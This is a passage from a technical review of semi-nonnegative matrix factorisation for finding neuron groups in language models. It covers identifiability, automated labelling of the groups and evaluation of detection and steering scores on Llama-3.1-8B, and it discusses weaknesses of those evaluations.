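Outside the half-space case, the sign constraint makes SNMF NP-hard even with a single group. If the coefficient vector y has length 1, the best group is z = Ay, which leaves an error of ‖A‖² − ‖Ay‖². The task is to find the nonnegative y that makes ‖Ay‖ largest. Without the sign constraint, the SVD gives the answer directly. Gillis and Kumar showed that an efficient method for the constrained problem could also determine whether a quadratic form can be negative on nonnegative vectors, a problem known to be intractable in general. Their proof concerns the worst case, and real activation tables may be easier.

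Some tables have no best answer at all. Gillis and Kumar give an example with two neurons and three tokens, whose activations are (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). For any small positive number δ, the groups (1, δ) and (−1, δ) nearly reproduce the table with the coefficients

Y = [1, 0, 1/(2δ); 0, 1, 1/(2δ)]

(Their printed version contains a negative entry by mistake.) The squared error is 2δ². At δ = 0.01 it is 0.0002, and both groups have a coefficient of 50 at the third token, where they almost cancel. A smaller δ always gives a better fit, but at δ = 0 the groups are exact opposites and cannot produce the third token. An algorithm could therefore keep reducing the error while the coefficients grow without limit. Gillis and Kumar consider such tables unlikely in practice. Two nearly opposite groups with large coefficients at the same tokens would be a warning sign.

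### Different groups for the same table

The worked example in the previous section used the groups z₁ = (2, 1, 0, 0) and z₂ = (0, 0, −1, 3), with z₁ at token 1, z₂ at token 2 and their sum at token 3. The groups z₁ and z₂ − z₁ = (−2, −1, −1, 3) fit this table equally well, with the coefficients

Y = [1, 1, 2; 0, 1, 1]

In this factorisation, z₁ is present at token 2, but the other group cancels it exactly, so both of z₁'s neurons have zero activation there. Infinitely many other pairs fit, such as z₁ − ½z₂ and z₂ − ½z₁.

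Nonnegativity does exclude some pairs of groups. For instance, if the groups were z₁ + z₂ and z₂, token 1 would need a coefficient of −1. The nonnegative combinations of the groups form a cone, which must contain every token's activation vector. This requirement excludes cones that are too narrow but not those that are too wide. NMF also limits how wide the cone can be, but SNMF does not.

In this example, limiting each group to two nonzero weights leaves only multiples of z₁ and z₂, because any mixture of the two involves all four neurons. Sparsity alone therefore determines which neurons belong together and in what proportions, and nonnegativity determines only the sign.

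The outcome is different if the groups share a neuron. Let z₁ = (2, 0, 1, 0) and z₂ = (0, 2, 1, 0), again with one token for each group and one for their sum. The shared neuron cancels in the difference z₂ − z₁ = (−2, 2, 0, 0), which therefore has only two weights. Three pairs of groups now fit exactly and respect the limit:

| Groups | Coefficients at tokens 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|
| (2, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 1, 0) | 1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 1 |
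| (2, 0, 1, 0) and (−2, 2, 0, 0) | 1, 1, 2 and 0, 1, 1 |
| (0, 2, 1, 0) and (2, −2, 0, 0) | 1, 1, 2 and 1, 0, 1 |

The difference (−2, 2, 0, 0) has the same coefficients as z₂, so someone who labels groups by their strongest tokens would give both the same label. But the difference omits the shared neuron and gives a negative weight to a neuron from the other group. In the residual stream, the difference would promote the second concept and suppress the first.

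The same can happen with groups of realistic size. If two groups of 143 neurons share s neurons with equal weights, their difference involves 286 − 2s neurons. This fits within the limit of 143 if they share at least 72, about half of each group. Real weights will rarely cancel exactly, but the winner-take-all step can delete small remainders without worsening the fit much. The ambiguity therefore matters most for closely related concepts, such as the weekdays, which Shafran and colleagues expect to share neurons.

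Preferring sparse coefficients, as Gillis and Kumar suggested, would favour the original pair here, because its coefficients include two zeros and those of the other pairs include only one. The penalty that Parekh and colleagues put on the coefficients would also favour the original pair, because with each group scaled to length 1, the coefficients sum to 8.9 for that pair and 14.6 for the others. But this preference is an assumption about the text. If the first concept were present at all three tokens, the penalty would favour the wrong groups.

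### Conditions for a unique answer

A factorisation is essentially unique if its groups can only be reordered and rescaled. For NMF, a sufficient condition is that both factors are "sufficiently scattered". For the coefficients, this means that if each token's k coefficients are treated as a point, the points must spread almost to the edges of the region where all coordinates are nonnegative. They do if each group is the only one present at some token. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) explains that when both factors meet the condition, any other change to the groups would make some entries negative. *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) notes that the two factors are unlikely to both meet the condition in practice. The coefficients often meet it because they are sparse, but dense groups often do not.

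An identifiability result for SNMF must leave the signs in Z free. Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos (2017), in *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, proved one in which the coefficients must be scattered but the groups can be any linearly independent vectors. It also requires each group's coefficients to sum to 1 over the tokens, and the algorithm must choose the exact factorisation with the smallest determinant of ZᵀZ, which is the squared volume of the box that the groups span. In the example with the shared neuron, this determinant is 384 for the original pair and 1,536 for each of the other two, so minimising it selects the original pair, which the limit on weights fails to do. Shafran and colleagues' algorithm does not minimise this volume.

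In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) give what they believe is the first necessary and sufficient condition for a form of semi-nonnegative factorisation to recover the original sources. They study a network that encodes data as nonnegative activities, reconstructs the data exactly and keeps the squares of its weights and activities small. The network recovers the sources, up to constant shifts, if and only if the source values are spread widely enough to enclose a particular ellipse. Otherwise, the best solution mixes the sources, even though every activity is nonnegative. The ellipse depends on how much the sources' patterns overlap. In simulations, overlap caused mixing in some datasets and made separation possible in others. Groups with shared neurons usually overlap in this sense, so their recovery depends on both the text and the pattern of sharing.

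Sparsity can also give uniqueness without any constraint on signs. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (Cohen and Gillis, 2018) considers data points that each combine only some of r patterns. If each point leaves out at least ℓ patterns, on the order of r³/ℓ² points are enough for uniqueness, provided they are well spread among the possible combinations. Applying this to sparse neuron groups requires transposing the table so that each neuron is a data point. With 100 groups and neurons that each belong to only a few, the required number of neurons is on the order of a hundred, far below the 14,336 in a layer of Llama. This suggests that sparsity may well be enough to determine groups with little overlap.

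But the theorem requires a limit on how many groups each neuron can join. The winner-take-all step limits only how many neurons each group can have, so a single neuron could belong to all 100 groups. The theorem also assumes an exact fit and well-spread points. Cohen and Gillis show why the spread matters with an example of nine points, each a combination of two out of three patterns, that have exactly two valid factorisations. Such coincidences are unlikely in random data, and one additional point on any of the three planes would remove the ambiguity.

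| Source | Groups (Z) | Coefficients (Y) | Additional criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization*, on NMF | nonnegative, scattered | nonnegative, scattered | none |
| Fu and colleagues | any sign, independent | nonnegative, scattered | smallest volume |
| Dorrell and colleagues | any sign, independent | nonnegative after a shift, widely spread | small squared weights and activities |
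| Cohen and Gillis | few groups per neuron | any sign, independent | none |
| Shafran and colleagues | few neurons per group | nonnegative | none |

None of these theorems covers the combination in the last row. Two other results come closer but make different assumptions. *Identifiability in Two-Layer Sparse Matrix Factorization* (2021) gives a sufficient condition for identifiability when the positions of the nonzero entries are known in advance, whereas SNMF has to find them. In *Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (Abdolali and Gillis, 2020), it suffices that each pattern is absent from enough data points, but the coefficients at every point must sum to 1.

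Uniqueness can also be partial. Gillis and Rajkó (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, give conditions under which a single column of a factor is unique even if others are not. Their theorems concern NMF, but SNMF could behave similarly. For example, the group for a programming language could be well determined while the groups for the weekdays are poorly determined.

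### What selects the groups in practice

No theorem settles what selects the groups, but several choices probably do so jointly. This is an inference from the examples and theorems above, which Shafran and colleagues did not test. The limit on weights excludes most mixtures of groups that have little overlap. A small k forces each group to account for many tokens. The text determines whether concepts ever occur separately, and the uniqueness theorems suggest that this matters at least as much as the algorithm.

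When several answers remain, the one the algorithm finds depends on where it starts. In the example with the shared neuron, if it starts from the coefficients in the second row of the table of pairs, the regression returns z₁ and z₂ − z₁, the cut removes nothing, and the update leaves the coefficients unchanged, so further passes change nothing. If it starts from the coefficients in the earlier worked example, it moves towards z₁ and z₂, and the misplaced coefficients fall from 0.2 to 0.14 after one pass and 0.10 after two. Both runs use the same table, k and limit on weights.

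Sparser groups seem somewhat better at steering the model's text towards their concepts, but they are not consistently better at detecting those concepts. Shafran and colleagues kept 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the weights in each group for Llama, and describe 1 per cent as the best setting for both tasks. It gave the highest average steering score in all five layers tested for steering. In layer 23, the averages on a scale from 0 to 2 were 0.45 with 1 per cent, 0.41 with 5 per cent and 0.34 with 10 per cent. For detection, however, 10 per cent gave the highest average score in four of six layers.

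Shafran and colleagues report no runs without the winner-take-all step and none that allow negative coefficients, so their results can't separate the effects of nonnegativity and sparsity. They also left out PCA because earlier studies had found it worse than SAEs at steering. A direct test would keep the winner-take-all step but replace the update of Y with an ordinary regression, which allows negative coefficients. If the resulting groups were just as easy to interpret, nonnegativity would be a convenience for labelling but would not explain why the method finds parts.

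Shafran and colleagues compared random, k-means and SVD-based starts and concluded that SNMF is robust to initialisation. In layer 18 of Llama, for example, the average detection scores were 2.35, 2.45 and 2.26. This is good evidence that any of these starts will give groups of similar quality, but it does not show that the groups are the same, so the ambiguity could still matter. Each run's groups receive their own labels and test sentences, so the average measures only how well the groups match the labels from that run. In the example with the shared neuron, z₂ and z₂ − z₁ would get the same label, and both are more active at token 2 than at token 1, but the neurons that encode the concept differ between them. To check whether separate runs find the same neurons, researchers would have to match the groups across runs and compare their neurons, which Shafran and colleagues do not report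 doing.

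## Labelling a group and testing what activates it

The factorisation returns numbered groups without names. Someone has to look at the text where a group is active, write a label such as "weekdays" or "programming", and check that the label predicts where else the group will be active. Shafran and colleagues used language models to write both the labels and the test sentences.

### Naming a group from its strongest tokens

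To name a group, Shafran and colleagues give GPT-4o-mini the tokens with the largest entries in the group's row of Y, along with each token's entry and surrounding words. They instruct the model to ignore tokens whose entries are much smaller than the top ones and to look for a connection among the tokens themselves, using the surrounding words only if it finds none. The model must always choose the "simplest and most obvious" connection and state it in one sentence.

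The "resonate" group in Llama's first layer is easy to label because the label just names the word and its variations. For a group in layer 12, the strongest contexts include police who "enacted curfews", a programmer "establishing a coherent code layout" and schools that must "implement a comprehensive framework". The topics differ, so the label describes the shared act of implementing or establishing something. A group in layer 23 is present in phrases about stone carvings, the narratives of the ancients and forgotten texts in archives, and is labelled "historical documentation".

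Shafran and colleagues consider this direct link from groups to tokens a fundamental advantage over SAEs. The advantage seems modest, since an SAE's coefficients on the same tokens provide the same kind of list, and the researchers used such lists to label the matched-capacity SAE.

The prompt also makes some mistakes more likely. If a group is active at "bank" only in texts about money, a model that looks at the tokens first will probably label it "the word bank". In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this missed context. They distinguish it from missed syntax, where the label leaves out a surface pattern such as a shared word ending, and from noisy activation, where the examples have no coherent pattern. The SNMF prompt does not offer "no connection" as an answer, so even a group that captures only noise gets a label.

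### Labels from inputs and labels from outputs

A label based on Y describes the text that activates a group, but it may give little information about how the group affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active mainly in sentences about business competition but promotes words about war. Together, the descriptions of the feature's inputs and outputs suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

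Their cheapest way of finding an output-based label needs a single matrix multiplication. A language model has an unembedding matrix W_U, which converts the final residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. For a neuron group z, the calculation is

w = W_U LayerNorm(f), with f = W_V z

where LayerNorm is the model's final normalisation step. The highest entries of w belong to the tokens that the group promotes most directly, and the lowest to those it suppresses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the top and bottom 50 tokens to a language model and ask for a description. In a second method, they amplify the feature while the model reads 32 random snippets of text, and record which tokens' scores change most. This takes more computation but includes the effects of the later layers, which the multiplication ignores.

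They tested both kinds of label on SAE features and single neurons. For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, input-based labels correctly predicted which sentences would activate the neuron more in 85.6 per cent of cases, compared with 71.2 per cent for output-based labels from the vocabulary. Output-based labels did better when a judge had to pick out which of three sets of text the model had generated with the feature amplified. For residual-stream SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, the judge chose correctly with 56.5 per cent of the vocabulary labels and 49.2 per cent of the input-based ones, compared with the third expected from guessing. Combining evidence from inputs and outputs usually gave the best results on both tests.

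Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 SAE features.

| Relation between the labels | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that combine into a fuller description | 23% |
| Output label is a more general version of the input label | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

They considered only labels that had passed both tests, so input and output labels may agree less often in general. For one feature in a late MLP layer, the input label was about political events and milestones, while the output label was about days, weeks and months.

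Input-based labels suit early layers and output-based labels suit later ones. The direction that an early group adds to the residual stream still has to pass through most of the network, so the vocabulary tokens it matches at that point are a poor guide to its eventual effect. Near the end, little computation remains to change it. Shafran and colleagues therefore switch to vocabulary labels for the later layers when they test steering. For the detection test they take the labels from Y at every layer, which suits a test about inputs. In any layer, vocabulary labels cannot describe something that no token expresses, such as a position in the sentence.

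### The detection test

To test a label, Shafran and colleagues have a language model write five activating sentences that express the labelled concept and five neutral sentences that do not. They run all ten through the model under study and record the activation vector a at every token. The rest is arithmetic:

1. At each token, compute the cosine similarity between the group and the activations, cos(z, a) = z · a / (‖z‖ ‖a‖).
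2. Keep the highest similarity in each sentence, because a concept may appear in only one word.
3. Average these maxima over the five activating sentences and, separately, over the five neutral ones.
4. Take the logarithm of the first average divided by the second.

The concept detection score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two averages. If the averages are 0.40 and 0.02, the ratio is 20 and the score is ln 20 ≈ 3.0. A score of zero means the group matches both kinds of sentence equally well, and a negative score means it matches the neutral ones better.

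Cosine similarity removes the effect of activation size. With a plain projection z · a, a token with strong activations throughout the layer would score higher than one with weak activations, even if both matched the group equally well. Each group and each SAE feature has its own test sentences, so differences in activation size would distort comparisons between methods.

However, the label is based on the coefficients in Y, while the test uses cosine similarity. A coefficient measures how much of a group is combined with the other groups to reconstruct the activations, whereas the cosine compares the group with the entire activation vector. In the earlier example with a shared neuron, one valid factorisation used the groups (2, 0, 1, 0) and (−2, 2, 0, 0). At the third token, where the activations are (2, 2, 2, 0), the second group has a coefficient of 1 but a cosine similarity of 0. That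 token would help to name the group and then count against it in the test. A poor score can therefore result from overlap between groups even when the label describes the coefficients correctly.

### Scores in Llama-3.1-8B

The table gives the average scores with 1 per cent of the weights kept and a random start. The conversion to ratios assumes the logarithm is natural. Because the scores are averaged as logarithms, each ratio is a geometric mean, which a few extreme groups affect less than they would an ordinary average.

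| Layer | Mean score | Standard deviation | Ratio at the mean | Ratios within one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.99 | 1.55 | 20 | 4.2 to 94 |
| 6 | 1.67 | 1.39 | 5.3 | 1.3 to 21 |
| 12 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 2.2 | 0.9 to 5.8 |
| 18 | 2.35 | 1.68 | 10 | 2.0 to 56 |
| 25 | 1.89 | 1.72 | 6.6 | 1.2 to 37 |
| 31 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 1.6 | 0.9 to 3.0 |

Groups within a layer vary widely, so the layer's average is a poor estimate for any particular group. In layer 18, a group one standard deviation above the mean matches its concept 56 times as strongly as it matches neutral text, while a group one standard deviation below the mean matches its concept only twice as strongly.

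Shafran and colleagues suggest that the first layer scores highest because its activations have passed through fewer attention layers and so contain fewer entangled concepts. The test may also favour this layer. If a group responds to one word and the label names that word, the sentences written to activate the group will almost certainly contain it. With a label like "implementing or establishing", the sentence writer has many more choices, and the group may not respond to all of them.

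The low score in layer 31 might partly reflect the type of label. The last layer directly influences which token comes next, so its groups could have clear effects on the output without a clear pattern in the input. But depth alone doesn't explain the results, because layers 18 and 25 score much higher than layer 12. Starting from k-means also raised the last layer's average from 0.48 to 0.85.

Across the layers and models they tested, more than 75 per cent of the groups scored above zero. This result is weaker than it sounds, because about half would score above zero by chance even if the labels had nothing to do with the groups. A layer with half its labels correct and the rest arbitrary would therefore reach about 75 per cent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report 85.6 per cent for single neurons on nearly the same yes-or-no test, using raw activations instead of cosines. The model and the labelling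 data differ, so the two figures cannot rank groups against neurons, but they give no reason to think that groups are easier to label. The size of the scores in layers 0 and 18 is better evidence for the groups.

SNMF scored about as well as the public SAEs or better, and it beat the matched-capacity SAE, which was hard to train on so little text. These comparisons test each direction together with its label. The labels for the public SAEs came from Neuronpedia, which used a different labelling process and different source texts. Shafran and colleagues note that SNMF may score higher because good examples are easy to find in Y, which would mean better labels but not necessarily better directions.

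### What a high score leaves open

The prompt for neutral sentences specifies "a completely unrelated topic" and excludes any token related to the concept, which makes these sentences easy to distinguish from those about the concept. Suppose a group is labelled "Tuesday" but responds equally to every weekday. If the neutral sentences were about cooking or geology, the group would score as well as one that responded only to Tuesday. Sentences about Wednesday would expose the difference. The "resonate" group has the same problem. An unrelated sentence might lack both the word and the promotional style in which it appeared, so the test would not show which of them activates the group.

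A label that is too broad lowers the score, but often not by enough to reveal the problem. For example, a group that responds only to Python might have a similarity of 0.40 at mentions of Python and 0.02 everywhere else. With the label "Python", it scores 3.0. With the label "programming languages", perhaps only one of the five activating sentences mentions Python. Their average similarity is then 0.096, the ratio is 4.8 and the score is 1.57, which is close to the average for layer 6 even though four of the five sentences failed to activate the group.

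Labels that are too narrow may not lower the score. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tests that generate text from a label from tests that check whether the label fits known activating examples. A narrow label does well on the first kind, because all the text generated from it falls within the feature's range, but badly on the second, because it misses many of the known examples. The SNMF test is of the first kind, and the labelling prompt encourages narrow labels by ignoring tokens with smaller coefficients. A group for all weekdays whose strongest tokens were "Monday" could be labelled "Monday" and pass easily.

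*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) measures this asymmetry for neurons in an image classifier. The experiment introduced errors into the record of which images showed a concept and checked whether measures of fit got worse. One measure was precision, here the share of the concept's images that activate the neuron. In the classifier's final layer, adding wrong images to the record lowered precision in 99 per cent of cases, but removing correct ones lowered it in only 48 per cent. The correlation between activation and concept fell in 99 per cent of cases for both kinds of error. To calculate a correlation for an SNMF group, researchers would need its activity on a broad sample of text, including passages that activate it for reasons the label omits.

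Taking the logarithm of the ratio also causes problems when the averages are negative or small. Groups and activations can both contain negative numbers, so their cosine similarities can be negative. Taking the maximum over a sentence makes a negative average less likely but does not rule it out. If one average is negative and the other positive, the score is undefined. If the averages are −0.02 for activating sentences and −0.04 for neutral ones, the activating sentences match the group better, but the ratio is 0.5 and the score is −0.69. Shafran and colleagues do not report how they handled such cases. Even when both averages are positive, a small neutral average can dominate the score. Halving it from 0.02 to 0.01 adds 0.69 without any change in the group's response to its concept. Using the difference between the averages would avoid the undefined cases, but it would be harder to compare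 across methods whose similarities have different typical sizes.

The maximum also depends on the number of tokens, because a longer sentence has more chances to contain a high similarity. Under the prompt, activating sentences must include all the key terms and structures in the label, which could easily make them longer than the neutral ones. Matching the lengths would remove this possible advantage. Since the dataset used for the factorisation was also machine-written, success on these sentences is weak evidence about ordinary text. Held-out text and random groups are needed to establish how high a score would be without a real concept.

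### How reliable automatic labels are

Kim and colleagues describe a loop in which language models both write the labels and judge them, with no correct answers to compare against. The SNMF test is only partly circular in this way. A language model determines what counts as an example of the concept, but the score comes from the activations of the model under study, so a label can't score well just because it sounds plausible to a judge.

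Judges may be one of the stronger parts of such pipelines. In *C²R* (2026), GPT-5-mini read SAE feature labels and predicted whether each feature would be active on unseen text. Its answers matched human annotators' answers 97.3 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. This agreement shows that people and the model interpret labels similarly, but both can predict wrongly when a label omits half of what the feature does.

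The choice of examples is a larger source of error. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored SAE features of two language models while varying the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the labels and the wording of the labels. Together these choices caused more variation than the design of the SAE on all four of their metrics. They expressed reliability as the share of variance due to stable differences between features, treating anything below 0.5 as poor. For their most stable metric, in which a language model uses the label to pick out activating texts, they found:

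| What changed | Reliability, Pythia-160M | Reliability, Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Random draw of examples | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 |

This instability did not show in the average scores. On Pythia, the mean for this metric stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora. But with a new sample from the same corpus, the ten best features overlapped with the previous ten about as often as chance would predict. If SNMF behaves similarly, its layer averages are fairly trustworthy, but the scores of individual groups could change considerably with five new sentences. SNMF chooses its labelling examples by taking the largest entries of Y, not at random, but the 200 sentences behind Y are a small sample. Repeating the labelling and testing for each group would show how much of its score is stable.

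A feature with a good label can also fail to activate on many texts similar to those that activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, showed a language model texts that activate a feature, without any label, and asked for similar ones. Among 1,347 SAE features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Flaws in the new texts do not appear to explain these failures. In a blinded comparison, human annotators rated 79 per cent of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its known examples, close to the 83 per cent for texts that did activate it. In early trials, adding automatic labels to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, which Tian and colleagues attribute to some labels being too general or imprecise. The same procedure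 would work for SNMF, with the top contexts from Y as examples, and would distinguish a bad label from an unreliable group.

A label also does not show whether a group responds to the same concept in other languages. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, selected SAE features of Gemma-3-27B that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content. These features were inactive on Serbian translations up to four times as often as on English paraphrases, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. They were inactive up to 1.35 times as often on Cyrillic as on Latin script, although Serbian text can be converted between the two letter by letter. The SNMF test requires its activating sentences to be in English, so a high score for "historical documentation" supports that label only for English text.

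Some of the uncertainty comes from writing labels in ordinary language. The label "the word resonate" could mean one exact spelling, all forms of the verb, or the idea of emotional appeal. Boggust and colleagues propose a structured notation in which the labeller must choose between an exact string, a word with its variants and a category of meaning, and can add a required context. These labels were about as accurate as ordinary descriptions, and their median length was 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for the two standard methods tested. For SNMF, such labels would make it clearer which near misses to use as neutral sentences. For example, if the label specifies all forms of "resonate", the neutral sentences should include "appeal" and "captivate" in the same promotional style.

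## Testing what a group causes by steering

A high detection score shows that a group is active when the text is about a concept, but not that the model uses the group. The output vectors of its neurons might cancel, so W_V z is close to zero and the group adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Or the group might add a large vector in a direction that has no effect on later layers. Neither would change the detection score, which depends only on activations.

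Steering tests a group's effect directly. Researchers keep the prompt fixed, amplify the group and check whether the model writes about the concept more often. An increase shows that the group can promote the concept, but researchers must remove the group to test whether the model needs it. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition (CODEC)*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues instead decompose hidden neurons' contributions to the output. SNMF factorises activations, not these contributions, so its groups need a separate causal test.

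### Amplifying a group by a measured amount

Shafran and colleagues prompt the model with "I think that" and amplify one group while the model writes the continuation. If z is the vector of the group's weights, adding αz to the neurons' activations changes the layer's output by αf, where f = W_V z.

The same α can mean very different things for two groups. The length of z depends on the scaling convention used in the factorisation, and later layers respond more to some directions than to others. The researchers therefore set the strength by how much it changes the model's predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(t) is the probability of token t without the intervention and q(t) its probability with it, then

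KL(p‖q) = Σ_t p(t) ln[p(t) / q(t)]

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose only two tokens are possible, each with probability 0.5. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.02. If it changes them to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51.

For small interventions, *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) approximates the KL divergence as (α²/2) vᵀGv, where α is the steering strength, v is the direction, and G describes how sensitive the output is to movement in each direction at that point in the text. A direction with a quarter of the sensitivity needs twice the α to reach the same divergence. In the paper's tests on four language models, the formula closely predicted the observed divergence. Setting strengths by KL divergence therefore prevents a method from scoring better just because its directions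 are longer or have more influence on the output.

Shafran and colleagues test both f and −f, because some groups may suppress a concept instead of promoting it. They use seven target values of the divergence for each sign and generate eight continuations for each of the 14 settings, which gives 112 texts per group.

### Scoring concept and fluency

GPT-4o-mini scores each text from 0 to 2 for how well it expresses the labelled concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency. The prompts come from AxBench, a 2025 steering benchmark by Wu and others in which simple baselines outperformed SAEs. Under the concept prompt, reproduced in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), the judge must ignore grammar and give 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it appears minimally or awkwardly, and 2 if the text incorporates it fully and naturally. Under the fluency prompt, reproduced in *Sweep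 Less, Steer More* (2026), the judge gives 0 to incomprehensible or repetitive text, 1 to text with noticeable errors, and 2 to nearly perfect text, whatever its subject. "Monday Monday Monday" could therefore score 2 for the concept of weekdays and 0 for fluency, while a well-written sentence about cooking would score 0 for the concept and 2 for fluency.

The main result is the harmonic mean of the concept score c and the fluency score s:

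H = 2cs / (c + s)

A high concept score cannot raise H much when fluency is poor. If a group scores 1.8 for its concept but 0.2 for fluency, H is 0.72 / 2 = 0.36. A group that scores 1 on both has an H of 1, although the ordinary average is 1 for both groups.

For each group, Shafran and colleagues keep the best result from the 14 settings. They do not specify whether they calculate H for each text and then average the results, or calculate H from the average scores of the eight texts. The two methods can give very different results. If four texts are on topic but incomprehensible and the other four are fluent but off topic, H is 0 for every text, but the average scores are both 1, which gives an H of 1.

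### Results by layer

The table shows the results for 100 groups per layer in Llama-3.1-8B, with 1 per cent of the weights kept and a random start.

| Layer | Mean H (0 to 2) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 16 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 23 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 31 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

Even the best layer scores less than a quarter of the maximum. If H is calculated for each text, a group could score 0.45 even if six of its eight texts failed completely and the other two fell short of perfect. Scores also vary widely between groups. In layer 8 the standard deviation is larger than the mean, and since scores cannot fall below zero, a minority of effective groups must be raising the average well above the typical score. The averages are fairly precise, with a standard error of about 0.03 in layer 23, so that layer's lead over its neighbours in the table is unlikely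 to be due to chance.

Steering in early layers gets relatively high concept scores but low combined scores, because it damages fluency. Shafran and colleagues explain that an early change passes through all the remaining layers, where it can disturb much more than the intended concept. They matched steering strengths by KL divergence, so the size of the initial disturbance probably doesn't fully explain the damage. But KL divergence measures the effect on a prediction, and the intervention continues as the model writes, so errors can accumulate.

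Another possible reason is that a group's direction may overlap little with the directions the output is most sensitive to. It would then need a very large α to reach the target divergence, which could take the activations far outside their normal range. Shafran and Geva found that a small number of directions account for most of the output's sensitivity, effectively 8 to 13 in early layers and 37 to 97 in deeper ones, out of several thousand dimensions. They did not study SNMF groups, so this explanation is a conjecture.

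Stronger steering generally increases expression of the target concept but makes the text less fluent, as it did in *From Stories to Features* (2026). The best setting for a group is therefore a compromise between the two, and the compromise seems to be worse in early layers.

### Comparison with SAEs and DiffMeans

SNMF scored higher than both kinds of SAE in every layer tested, and often matched or beat DiffMeans, a supervised method. In the abstract of the published version, Shafran and colleagues say that SNMF outperforms DiffMeans as well, but the results support this only in some layers. In Llama, SNMF's average scores were low, and the SAEs' were lower still. DiffMeans also scored low wherever SNMF matched or beat it.

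Steering also scored low in *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), which used the same scale from 0 to 2 but added a third score for whether the text still answered the prompt. Even at the best strength for each concept, SAE features had a non-zero harmonic mean of the three scores for only one concept out of ten. Directions from another method, HARP, averaged 0.78 for relevance to the concept but only 0.20 for the harmonic mean.

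The matched-capacity SAEs scored lower than SNMF despite extensive tuning. Shafran and colleagues trained 252 of them, varying the learning rate and the type and amount of sparsity, and chose among 2,520 saved versions. With only 100 features and a small dataset, weak sparsity made features active on too many tokens, while strong sparsity left many features permanently inactive. The SAEs' low scores are therefore good evidence that SNMF works better with very little text, but weaker evidence about SAEs in general.

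For the public SAEs, the researchers drew 100 features per layer at random from much larger sets, which probably include many rare concepts. SNMF's groups represent the strongest or most frequent patterns in a small dataset. If rare concepts are harder to elicit, SNMF could score higher even if its directions are no better. Researchers could separate the difficulty of the concepts from the quality of the directions by comparing how well DiffMeans steers towards the two sets of concepts. Shafran and colleagues ran DiffMeans on both sets but do not use the results this way in their discussion.

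DiffMeans, short for difference-in-means, starts from a concept's description. A language model writes 72 sentences that express the concept and 72 neutral ones, and the direction is

f = (mean MLP output over tokens in the concept sentences) − (mean over tokens in the neutral sentences)

DiffMeans is simple but a demanding baseline. Shafran and Geva found that moving along DiffMeans directions affected the output 90 per cent more than moving along random directions, and 26 per cent more than moving along linear probes, which are trained to detect a concept. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) found that mean-difference vectors steered better than some single SAE features on a test of instruction following, although the best SAE feature outperformed them in one setting. It is therefore impressive that SNMF often matches DiffMeans without receiving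 labels during factorisation.

Shafran and colleagues attribute DiffMeans's weakness in early layers to its averaging over tokens. Suppose each concept sentence has 20 tokens, one of which is "Python". In the first layer, little information has moved between tokens, so the other 19 mostly represent their own words, and "Python" contributes only a twentieth of the average. By later layers, attention has spread the topic to more tokens. Unlike DiffMeans, which combines everything in one vector, SNMF can assign unrelated words to separate groups.

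Random variation among the other words would probably not ruin the direction. If their vectors were independent and had the same length as the vector for "Python", 72 sentences of each kind would give a direction with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the correct one. Systematic differences are a more serious problem. If sentences about Python also often mention developers and files, these concepts remain in the average however many sentences there are. The researchers could have tested their explanation by averaging only over the tokens that mention the concept.

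### Keeping the best of 14 settings

Choosing the best setting for each group raises the group's score even if steering does nothing. Suppose a direction has no effect, and one continuation in ten gets an H of 1 by chance while the rest get 0. The true average is 0.10, but the highest average across 14 settings with eight texts each would typically be about 0.30, which is close to the reported scores for layers 16 and 31.

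Chance probably matters less than this example assumes. In layer 0, the mean was only 0.10 even with the best setting chosen, so accidental successes must have been rarer there. But the labels in later layers come from a different procedure and may be broader and easier to match by accident. *From Stories to Features* corrects for accidental matches by subtracting the score of an unsteered text with the same prompt. Shafran and colleagues don't report this baseline or scores for random directions under the same procedure.

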